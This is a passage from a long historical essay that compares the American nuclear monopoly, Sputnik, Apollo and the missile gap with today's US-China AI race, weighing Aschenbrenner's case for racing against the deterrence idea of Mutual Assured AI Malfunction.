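NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, gave the American government's fullest reasons for rejecting preventive war. It argued that an atomic attack alone would not force a surrender, and that Soviet forces could then overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Truman rejected the idea publicly that September. The military objection came from the small size of the arsenal and would have weakened as the arsenal grew. The moral objection, which did not depend on the arsenal's size, is the one that bears on AI, because a country that expects to benefit from a decisive advantage has to be willing to use it.

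### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet physicists could tell without help from spies that a bomb might work. In 1941 Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough. They had started from a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, who used it for his own calculation in Birmingham. The German invasion that June stopped their work.

In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow the British MAUD report, which said a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it, because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin set up a small project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov in September 1942, but it was still a laboratory effort in May 1945, when Kurchatov and Beria were asking for just 400 more people for the lab.

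Until August 1945 the Soviet leadership had good intelligence about the bomb but felt little urgency. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, in a country that had lost some 26 or 27 million people in the war. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it. The American success also showed that a bomb would work, which Manhattan Project scientists had been unsure of until about 1943. A country that wins a race to invent something thus shows its rivals that the invention is possible and gives them a reason to hurry.

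According to Gordin, the scientists building the Soviet bomb felt almost no moral doubt about arming Stalin, because the Americans had already built a bomb and used it on a country that had none.

Uranium was the main obstacle to a Soviet bomb. Groves had quietly obtained control of 97% of the world's known deposits, and in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where to find enough. Its scientists located 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. Few people had ever looked for uranium, so the known deposits were a poor guide to what existed. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare uranium to AI chips, which governments can also restrict. Chip factories are much harder to build than mines, so restrictions on chips might last longer.

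Spies helped the Soviet project. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, separately told the Soviet Union that a plutonium bomb needed implosion. Soviet scientists could not yet have discovered this themselves because they had no plutonium samples to test. Historians differ on how much more the spies provided. Gordin says they conveyed the basic idea of implosion without formulas or dimensions. Holloway thinks Fuchs gave a rather detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, and that the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of it. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

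Kurchatov wrote that espionage let him "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". Holloway estimates that it saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Gordin puts its value lower because so much was public. The Smyth Report, the American government's history of the project, appeared six days after Hiroshima and explained which plants a country would need and in what order. Beria also distrusted the stolen papers so much that he had parallel laboratories check them repeatedly, which used up some of the time they saved.

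By all of these estimates, the monopoly would have been short even without spies, lasting perhaps five or six years instead of four. Theft could shorten an AI lead by much more. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the key algorithms in an hour's call. Fuchs's warning about plutonium was at least as brief, but the Soviet Union then needed years to build reactors and factories, whereas China already has data centres.

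### Guessing when the monopoly would end

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb ranged from two years to never. Gordin observes that forecasters had only two cases to reason from. The United States had taken about three and a half years, and Germany had not succeeded. They had to assume the rest. Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues considered them excellent and tended to estimate about five years. Officers and diplomats who had dealt with Soviet officials during the war thought them incompetent and gave much longer estimates.

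Groves estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on his control of uranium, which was secret, so he could not explain it to most of the people he was trying to persuade. The United States had no spies in the Soviet Union. Truman had abolished the wartime intelligence service in September 1945 and did not have a central replacement until 1947. By 1949 the usual estimate was a compromise of five to ten years, which nobody could really defend.

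The Soviet bomb came sooner than that, but later than 1947, the date Kurchatov had first promised. The Americans detected the test by filtering radioactive dust from the air over the North Pacific.

Gordin also complains that forecasters seldom said what they were forecasting. A forecast could refer to a first test, a bomb that an aircraft can carry, or a stockpile, and these milestones are years apart. Estimates of how far China trails in AI have the same fault when they do not specify the milestone, which could be a comparable model, enough chips to run it widely, or weapons that use it.

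The end of the monopoly led straight to another race, this time for the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller and other advocates already wanted a crash programme to build it, and they won the argument because of the Soviet atomic test. Truman announced the programme in January 1950, and within a month Stalin had signed decrees for a Soviet one. The United States tested a device of about ten megatons in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested its equivalent design in November 1955, so the second American lead lasted three years.

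### Do nuclear weapons help countries get their way?

The American monopoly is a small sample because it lasted only four years and involved one rival. Political scientists have studied many more cases of compellent threats, which countries use to make another country change what it is doing. Countries use deterrent threats to keep another country from starting something.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, analysed 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a country backed a demand with a threat of force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met every demand without the challenger having to use force. By that standard, the threat that preceded the 1991 Gulf War failed, because Iraq ignored the ultimatum to leave Kuwait and the coalition had to fight.

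Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded at coercion 20% of the time, and non-nuclear challengers 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%, compared with 33% in all other cases. After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers. They argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to what coercion usually requires, such as seizing territory or freeing hostages. They also argue that using the weapons would harm the challenger so much, through sanctions and new enemies, that targets rarely believe the threat.

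Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for one possible flaw, that nuclear powers might pick harder fights, and found the reverse. Of nuclear challengers' demands, 51% concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other challengers.

Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014) draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. In it, Matthew Kroenig, Miriam Krieger and Hans Noel accept that nuclear powers' threats succeed no more often than others'. After 1945, nuclear challengers succeeded in 10 of 49 cases (20%) and other challengers in 16 of 69 (23%), so much of the larger gap in the full data comes from the years before anyone had the bomb. But they argue that success per threat is the wrong measure, because nuclear powers threaten far more often. They estimate that a nuclear state makes a compellent threat about once in every 1,000 opportunities and a non-nuclear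 state about once in 16,000. Nuclear states therefore have about fourteen times as many successes per opportunity.

Nuclear powers also tend to be large countries with interests around the world, and they might make more threats even without the bomb. A better test is to look at threats between two nuclear powers, where the side with more warheads made all seven. This suggests that nuclear superiority makes countries bolder, although the Soviet Union was also stronger than China in other ways, as India was stronger than Pakistan. Even if superiority does have this effect, about four in five threats by countries that have it still fail.

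Most of these disputes had no nuclear element. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) count only ten real nuclear compellent threats since 1945, of which about 30% succeeded. They expect such threats to work best when they come as a shock, because a target that knows about the weapon and still enters a crisis is probably determined to resist. Their main example is Japan in 1945, which Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistics leave out because it was already at war. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner, since a secret leap in AI might also shock a rival into giving way. But the shock would be greatest at the beginning, and Stalin had already adjusted to the atomic bomb by 1946.

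### Who made the non-proliferation treaty

The bargain Aschenbrenner describes resembles the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, nearly nineteen years after the monopoly ended. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested bombs.

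The United States negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union. The two countries co-chaired the disarmament talks in Geneva and submitted identical drafts in August 1967. Each had its own reasons to keep the number of nuclear powers small, and the Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb.

The United States relied mainly on secrecy to protect its monopoly. In 1946 Congress cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb, and Britain then built its own. The United States offered peaceful nuclear technology later, starting with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953. Gordin calls that programme counterproductive as a measure against proliferation. India, for instance, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

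Aschenbrenner is right that American power mattered. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want bombs, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. But the approach that worked was a joint effort by two heavily armed rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. It is at least as good a precedent for an early agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous AI from everyone else.

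### Whether superintelligence would be different

Aschenbrenner's best answer to this is that a country with superintelligence might be able to disarm any rival, which the United States could not have done to the Soviet Union with a few dozen atomic bombs. He imagines sensors that find every missile submarine, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile, which together would let a country threaten its rivals without bluffing.

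For that to work, the disarming attack would have to be almost perfect. If a rival has *n* launchers and the attacker destroys each with independent probability *p*, then:

**chance that no launcher survives = pⁿ**

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would destroy them all only about 37% of the time. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, it would need about 99.95% reliability against each launcher, in an operation it can never fully rehearse. Missile defences could help by intercepting missiles from a few surviving launchers. These figures assume that each strike succeeds or fails independently, which might not be true. A single cyberattack might disable every launcher, or one mistaken assumption by the attacker might leave them all intact.

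A lead in AI would also have to last long enough for the leader to build weapons with it. Holloway cites a study from the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, which concluded that the United States could not have won a war against the Soviet Union with the roughly 1,000 bombs it had in 1953. By 1957 it had thousands of weapons, many of them hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert, but by then the Soviet Union could strike back. Aschenbrenner expects automated research and industry to drastically shorten the delay between gaining a lead and deploying the weapons. The case for racing depends heavily on whether he is right, because building factories and running field tests take time even when the designs are brilliant.

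Finally, American leaders would have to be willing to act. Mateusz, a researcher writing for the think tank Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States did not use its lead in the 1950s to attack Moscow, or attack Pyongyang in the early 2000s before North Korea had a bomb, and doubts that it would attack China to protect a lead in AI. If it would not, winning the race would lose most of its supposed benefit.

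### From monopoly to deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the same nuclear history but recommends against a race for dominance. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and now leads AI at Meta. In their account, the attempt at a nuclear monopoly gave way to mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared attack because the other could destroy it in return.

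"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that AI is heading for a standoff similar to nuclear mutual assured destruction, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A country that sees a rival close to superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival will either lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else. Either outcome would put the country's survival at risk, so it has a strong reason to wreck the project first. It could begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, then openly attack the cooling or power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Burying a large data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or insiders. If every government knows this, none should expect a bid for monopoly to succeed.

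Hendrycks and colleagues therefore reject the congressional commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, arguing that China would notice the project and would not wait to be dominated. They still want the United States to compete by making its own advanced chips and adopting AI weapons. To keep the standoff stable, they suggest building data centres far from cities, agreeing on which AI projects are threatening, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

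The nuclear precedent fits MAIM imperfectly. Mutual assured destruction discouraged countries from using weapons they already had, while MAIM has to stop them from building something new. No threat of sabotage stopped the Soviet Union from building its bomb in the 1940s. The United States later considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but did not do it.

The main objection is that countries may not be able to see enough of one another's AI projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that the standoff is stable only if countries have a clear view of rival projects and a reliable way to disrupt them. Security would have to stop terrorists from stealing a model while still letting rival governments observe and interfere. They think both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.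 In 1949 the United States was watching for a Soviet bomb but did not expect one for years, and it learned of the first test afterwards from radioactive dust. Satellite photographs can show a large data centre but not what its chips are computing.

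## Sputnik and the "Sputnik moments" of AI

The Soviet Union surprised the United States again on 4 October 1957, when it put Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The Soviets had tested their first atomic bomb in secret, and President Truman could choose when to tell the public. Sputnik was public from the start, and radio amateurs around the world could hear it beeping. In the popular story, Americans were frightened, spent heavily on science and reached the Moon first, twelve years later.

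A "Sputnik moment" now means a rival's success that shocks a country into action. The phrase supports the premise that a rival is close behind or already ahead. It also implies that alarm is good for a country, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that began in ancient China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the best player in the world. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, made these matches famous as China's Sputnik moment. He writes in *Excerpt*, a passage from his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), that more than 280 million people in China watched the games against Lee Sedol. Less than two months after Ke Jie lost, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world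 in AI by 2030, which called for more funding, policy support and national coordination. Kai-Fu Lee welcomed this mobilisation, and investors like him had a stake in it.

A Harvard Belfer Center report gives a stronger version, in which Xi Jinping reacted personally to the champion's defeat, declared that China had to lead and set the targets himself. The direct evidence for a link is weaker than this account suggests. Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI* reports that two unnamed professors who had advised the government told The New York Times that the Go defeats played a role in the plan's ambitions. According to *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), the professors themselves used the words "Sputnik moment" and said that officials immediately began to reconsider their AI strategy.

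But planning had started earlier. In March 2015, a year before the Lee Sedol match, Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, proposed a national AI project called "China Brain", China Daily (2015) reported. He compared it to the Apollo Moon programme and invited the armed forces to join because they had money, according to Perez, in *'China brain' project seeks military funding as Baidu makes artificial intelligence plans*. That July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "Internet Plus" policy that covered AI. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016 to carry out the 2015 policy, according to its opening lines in CSET's translation, *Internet+ Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. On 10 March 2016, when the Lee Sedol match had barely begun, Beijing Review reported that people in the industry already expected more state support that year.

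Ke Jie's defeat came too late to explain the 2017 plan. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) records that experts met at the Chinese Academy of Engineering on 1 September 2016, more than eight months before Ke lost, to discuss a strategy for leading in AI by 2030. Lee Sedol's defeat is a better candidate because it came less than six months before that meeting. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) mentions it but gives more weight to the spread of the internet and sensors, the growth of data, and demand from cities and factories. Pan Yunhe, who wrote the paper, later headed the advisory committee for the 2017 plan, so his list is good evidence of what the planners had in mind. Ding calls it a myth that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan, but also describes the Lee Sedol match as a turning point. These claims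 are consistent if China was already planning for AI and AlphaGo's victory made it a higher priority.

The plan was also a poor example of a single-minded race. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, wrote that it was "not a moonshot". He contrasted it with the simple, clear aim of putting a man on the Moon and likened it to a letter to Santa, with some phrases included only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) adds that China's large internet companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets.

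Americans nevertheless came to treat the plan's 2030 goal as a declaration of intent. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, had helped to raise AI's priority in Beijing, and people in Washington then took the resulting plan as evidence that China was racing.

### DeepSeek and the United States

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. Anyone could download it free, and DeepSeek's chatbot soon topped Apple's list of free apps. On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). The next day the chip company Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value.

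Andreessen's post made no recommendations, but others soon did. Five days later Rampell (2025), a partner at his firm, published *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*. Rampell admitted that the analogy was imprecise but thought it understated the event, because software spreads in a way that rockets cannot. He wanted open-source AI and light regulation, both of which would suit a firm that invests in start-ups.

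Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, took up the phrase "Sputnik moment" in a speech on 27 January, *Artificial Intelligence* (Schumer 2025). In a second speech, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he warned of the consequences if China reached AGI first and asked for legislation and investment.

In April 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told it that his worst fears had come true. Thierer (2025), *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, asks Congress to override or suspend the nearly 1,000 AI proposals then before state and local governments, and argues that export controls will not contain Chinese AI. At the same hearing, Tim Fist of IFP argued in Fist (2025), *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, that export controls were the main, and perhaps the only, obstacle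 to China catching up.

People were still using the phrase in 2026. In a Washington Examiner opinion article that July, *China's Sputnik moment*, Siskind (2026) identifies the modern Sputnik as an AI model trained in China by an adversary, and presents the AI race as one that President Trump can win where President Biden failed. Eleven days later, *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), published by the Chinese Communist Party's People's Daily Online, rejected the label. It attributes the label to a Cold War mentality and contrasts the military rivalry of 1957 with DeepSeek's free release. It calls for international cooperation and an end to chip restrictions. DeepSeek's openness is a real difference from Sputnik, but the claim that China innovates without trying to outcompete its rivals is hard to reconcile with the 2017 plan, whose stated purposes include building China's "first-mover advantage" (DigiChina,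 *Full Translation*, 2017).

| Who | View of the Sputnik label | What they wanted done |
|---|---|---|
| Rampell | Accepts it with reservations | Open-source AI, light regulation |
| Schumer | Accepts it | New laws and investment |
| Thierer | Accepts it | Open-source AI, limits on state laws, no reliance on export controls |
| Fist | Calls it technically misleading | Export controls, research prizes, a government team to assess foreign models |
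| People's Daily Online | Rejects it | Cooperation, no chip restrictions |

Yuen Foong Khong found that leaders use an analogy such as Munich to judge both how high the stakes are and what to do. The Sputnik analogy mostly conveys the stakes. NOTUS's *China’s DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers* found members of Congress alarmed but divided over how to respond, and the people in the table could all use DeepSeek to argue for policies they already favoured.

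### What the satellite showed

Sputnik 1 weighed 84 kilograms and did little except transmit radio beeps. The rocket that launched it, the R-7, mattered more. It was the world's first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents, and it had made its first successful long-range flight that August. In November another R-7 launched Sputnik 2, which weighed half a tonne and carried a dog. Anyone could infer that Soviet rockets were powerful enough to reach the United States.

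But a satellite does not have to hit a target or survive re-entry, and the R-7's dummy warhead had broken up on the way down in August. One launch also could not show how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The Soviet lead in lifting power came partly from a lag in warhead design, because Soviet engineers had designed the rocket to carry an early, very heavy hydrogen bomb, while American designers were making lighter bombs that needed smaller rockets.

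The United States announced in July 1955 that it would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from mid-1957 to the end of 1958. A committee chose the Navy's Vanguard, which needed a largely new rocket, over a proposal from Wernher von Braun's Army team. In September 1956, one of von Braun's rockets climbed about 1,100 kilometres. It could probably have put a small satellite into orbit, a year before Sputnik, if its final stage had been live, but the Army had orders not to try and the stage carried ballast. After Sputnik, the Army got permission and launched Explorer 1 within 84 days, on 31 January 1958.

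President Eisenhower had a reason not to hurry and to prefer a satellite that looked scientific. He wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, but nobody knew whether a country could legally object to a satellite passing over it. A secret policy paper of May 1955 suggested that a small scientific satellite could help establish "freedom of space". Two months later Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", which would have allowed mutual inspection flights by aircraft, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Sputnik then set the precedent in space for him by crossing many countries without any government protesting. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States a good turn. The United States relied on this precedent for its spy satellites from 1960. There is no good evidence that Eisenhower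 let the Soviet Union go first on purpose, but being second harmed him less than it seemed to.

Sputnik did not surprise Eisenhower. His intelligence agencies had predicted that the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957, and American U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956. The flights were secret, so he could not use them to reassure anyone. On 9 October he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". This sounded complacent to people who did not have his intelligence.

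### Who was alarmed

Opinion polls from the first weeks do not show a panic. Gallup polled people in Washington and Chicago, and about half called Sputnik a serious blow to American prestige, but about 60% expected the United States to make the next great scientific advance. Samuel Lubell, who polled through long interviews, found that most people repeated Eisenhower's explanation of the satellite and few repeated his critics' charges. In a survey that spring, more than half of Americans had never heard of satellites.

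The newspapers were more excited. The New York Times mentioned the satellite in 279 articles between 6 and 31 October. In *Roots of the Space Race* (1991), the journalism scholar Jack Lule studied the language of the coverage and found that the papers largely presented the launch as a national defeat.

On 17 October George Reedy, an aide to Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, advised him that Sputnik could "blast the Republicans out of the water" and make him president. Johnson opened hearings in November, with Edward Teller, an advocate of the hydrogen bomb, as the first witness. Generals, aircraft companies and university scientists had programmes that needed money, and many sincerely believed that the country had fallen behind.

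Three historians have built on this evidence. Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993), argues that Eisenhower was broadly right about the military balance but failed to convince the public. Kim McQuaid's *Sputnik Reconsidered* (2007) treats the nationwide panic as largely an image that politicians, the press and interested experts created. Yanek Mieczkowski, in *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* (2013), also finds that critics inflated the alarm, and defends the president's refusal to match every Soviet feat.

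Their case is strongest for October. By the end of the year some of the worry was real, whoever had started it. Eisenhower's approval rating fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November, though a recession and his decision to send troops to desegregate a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, may also have contributed. In December the first attempt to launch a Vanguard satellite ended in an explosion on the launch pad, in front of the world's press.

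In *…The Heavens and the Earth* (1985), his history of the early space age, Walter McDougall argues that Sputnik caused a deeper change. Before it, many American leaders distrusted government direction of research in peacetime. Afterwards both parties accepted that the state should plan and pay for new technology to increase national power, an arrangement McDougall calls technocracy and regards with some dread. His argument requires only that a few hundred officials, legislators and scientists changed their minds, even if the public was not frightened. Eisenhower shared McDougall's worry, and warned in his farewell address of January 1961 that a "scientific-technological elite" might capture public policy.

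### What the alarm paid for

| Result | Created | Money | Was it about speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | February 1958 | $520 million at first | Partly |
| National Defense Education Act | September 1958 | About $1 billion over four years | No |
| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | October 1958 | $5.9 billion in 1966, its peak year | Only after 1961 |
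| Apollo Moon programme | May 1961 | About $25 billion | Yes |

ARPA, now called DARPA, began as a way to stop the Army, Navy and Air Force from fighting over space projects. Within two years it had lost most of that work to NASA and the armed services, and it survived by backing long-term research that they would not fund. From 1962 it supported university computing, including much of the early work on AI, and in 1969 it started the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. This computing work was probably the most valuable result of the Sputnik alarm. It was done under programme managers who had money, few rules and years to wait for results, not as part of a sprint.

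The education act paid for student loans, graduate fellowships, language teaching and school laboratory equipment. Barbara Barksdale Clowse's *Brainpower for the Cold War* (1981) and Wayne Urban's *More Than Science and Sputnik* (2010) both trace it to people who had wanted federal aid for education for years. Officials were already working on a scholarship bill before Sputnik's launch. Two congressional Democrats from Alabama, Lister Hill and Carl Elliott, used the crisis to overcome opponents of federal involvement in schools, helped by the word "defense" in the act's title.

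The act's effects are hard to isolate. College enrolment roughly doubled in the 1960s, but the baby boomers were reaching college age and would have pushed it up anyway. There is better evidence on the new science courses that the National Science Foundation funded in the same period. *The Effects of New Science Curricula on Student Performance* (Shymansky, Kyle and Alport, 1983) combined 105 experimental studies and found that pupils taking the new courses generally did better than those taking traditional ones. The foundation had begun funding the first of these courses, in physics, in 1956, the year before Sputnik.

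Defenders of the analogy can make a good case from this record. Voters and legislators tend to neglect research and education because the benefits arrive long after the next election. A scare can correct that neglect even if the danger is exaggerated. The same could be true of AI. American Affairs calls DeepSeek's technical advances overstated but says the reaction exposed a real complacency about Chinese ability.

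However, a shock leads governments to fund whatever plans are ready. In 1958 these included a good education bill, and in China in 2016 they included a strategy that Robin Li and others had been promoting since 2015. The same American alarm also led to spending on missiles to close a gap that did not exist. Someone who wants a Sputnik moment for AI is betting on which proposals will be ready when it comes. This defence also does little to support the race argument, because loans, laboratories and long-term research grants would have been good investments even if the Soviet Union had launched nothing.

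### The race to the Moon

Apollo is the exception, because its purpose was to get there first. In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and the American-backed invasion of Cuba failed a few days later. President Kennedy asked which space contest the United States could win. Von Braun replied that the United States had an excellent chance of being first to land people on the Moon, since this would take a rocket about ten times more powerful than any in existence and the Soviet Union would have to build a new one too. Kennedy therefore chose the Moon landing, a goal distant enough to offset the Soviet lead.

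Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its height and landed two astronauts on the Moon in July 1969. Money, a deadline and a clear goal brought success because engineers broadly knew by 1961 what they had to build. The Manhattan Project had succeeded in much the same way and for the same reason.

The Soviet Union was a less serious competitor than the Americans feared. It did not commit to landing a cosmonaut on the Moon until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, and rival design bureaus kept competing for funding. Kennedy had suggested a joint expedition in September 1963. Eisenhower, by then retired, said that anyone who would spend $40 billion on a race to the Moon for national prestige was "nuts".

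Haste led to the deaths of three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, when a fire broke out during a ground test in a capsule filled with pure oxygen, behind a hatch they could not open quickly. NASA stopped crewed flights for 20 months to redesign the craft, and still met the deadline. The Soviet programme's shortcuts were worse. To save time and money, its managers never built a stand for firing the Moon rocket's complete 30-engine first stage, so they could test it only by launching the rocket, and all four launches failed.

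Neither country gained a lasting advantage from coming first. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and put the first human in orbit, but within a decade it had fallen behind. The United States landed people on the Moon first, but stopped going there in December 1972. Apollo's economic returns were respectable but not extraordinary. *Moonshot*, by the economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley (2023), found that NASA's spending increased output and employment in space-related manufacturing, by amounts similar to those from other kinds of government spending.

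Apollo has two weaknesses as a model for AI. Landing on the Moon was a fixed and public goal, so everybody could see who had won, whereas people disagree even about the definition of AGI. The Soviet Union was also embarrassed by losing the Moon race but remained a superpower for another two decades. Apollo is therefore no guide to the permanent defeat that Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks could follow from losing the race to superintelligence. If he is wrong about that, the Soviet experience suggests that coming second is bearable.

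### DeepSeek by the same measures

Sputnik did something nobody had done before, whereas Fist estimates that DeepSeek's models were about eight months behind the best American ones, on par with those from the middle of 2024. That estimate is based mainly on V3, the general model underneath R1. For R1, the gap was perhaps four months, since OpenAI had previewed a step-by-step reasoning model in September 2024. Fist also points out that Sputnik was entirely Soviet, while DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips and used a design that Google researchers had invented.

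The Soviet bomb of 1949 is therefore a better match. In both cases a follower arrived sooner than most people expected, with some help from the leader's work. OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have exploited its models, which recalls the argument over how much the atomic spies had contributed. This comparison is less encouraging for advocates of racing, because it is about how quickly a lead can disappear.

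DeepSeek's real surprise was cost. The company put the computing for V3 at $5.6 million, a figure that leaves out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Fist reckons this was about a tenth of the cost of an equivalent American model from eight months earlier. He adds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year anyway, and concludes that V3 was not far off the trend. His figures are kinder to DeepSeek than that. At fourfold a year:

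**expected fall over eight months = 4^(8/12) ≈ 2.5 times**

A tenfold fall would normally take about 20 months, so DeepSeek was roughly a year ahead of the trend. The estimate for the American model is uncertain, but this was a real achievement in efficiency. Many investors wrongly concluded that AI would soon need far fewer advanced chips. A year later, Siegler wrote in *DeepSought* that the Sputnik moment had "sputtered", though he thought it had taught people something. In 2026 American models were still some months ahead.

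Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thought the analogy revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. But the surprise deserves more attention than that. In 1957 the president had secret evidence he could not share, whereas in 2025 Washington was caught off guard even though DeepSeek had published its research. Only ten months earlier, Thierer had told Congress that American companies were firmly in the lead. As a remedy, Fist proposed a small government team, including people who had worked on the most advanced models, to assess foreign systems before they make headlines. The team would cost very little compared with a crash programme and would be useful whether or not China is racing.

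The change in policy was much smaller than in 1958. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on the day R1 came out, and the next day he announced Stargate, a private data-centre venture with a planned investment of $500 billion. Both came before Andreessen's post. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, then argued that DeepSeek made the repeal more important, so the shock served to justify a decision already made. Members of both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, according to Cheddar's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the pause on state AI laws that Thierer wanted. Congress passed nothing like the education act. The nearest thing to a new NASA was the Genesis Mission, which came ten months after R1 with no new money.

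## The missile gap, and rivals who really were ahead

The rocket that launched Sputnik was also an ICBM. For the next four years many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of ICBMs, far more than the United States, but in the middle of 1961 the Soviets had four. Opponents of racing on AI often cite this "missile gap", and Haydn Belfield groups it with the race against Germany to build an atomic bomb, as races that only one side was running. The missile gap is good evidence that governments can imagine a race that isn't happening. It is harder to say whether they usually do, because in other contests the Soviet Union was doing more than Americans knew.

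### How the belief arose

In the spring of 1957 the Eisenhower administration asked a group of experts how best to protect civilians in a nuclear war. The Security Resources Panel (1957), better known as the Gaither committee after its first director, widened the question to American defence as a whole. It reported on 7 November, four days after the launch of Sputnik 2.

The panel thought the Soviet Union had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development". It worried most about the American bombers that would have to strike back after a Soviet attack. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), its report, warned that by 1959 these bombers could be "almost completely vulnerable" to a missile attack. The panel wanted an initial force of 600 American ICBMs instead of the planned 80, and fallout shelters across the country. It conceded in a footnote that nobody could know the Soviet numbers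 precisely.

The report was top secret, but someone leaked it to The Washington Post. On 20 December the newspaper reported that the panel saw the country "in the gravest danger in its history", as Schultz, McDonald and Widlake recount in *National Reconnaissance* (2012). Official forecasts were also secret, but politicians argued in public from what they had heard of them. The table draws on *National Reconnaissance*, an internal post-mortem in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

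| Forecast made | By | For | Soviet ICBMs forecast | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 1960 | 500 | 2 |
| December 1957 | All agencies jointly | Mid-1961 at the latest | 500 | 4 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | End of 1960 | 36 | 2 |
| February 1960 | All agencies jointly | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| September 1961 | All agencies jointly | September 1961 | 10–25 | 4 |

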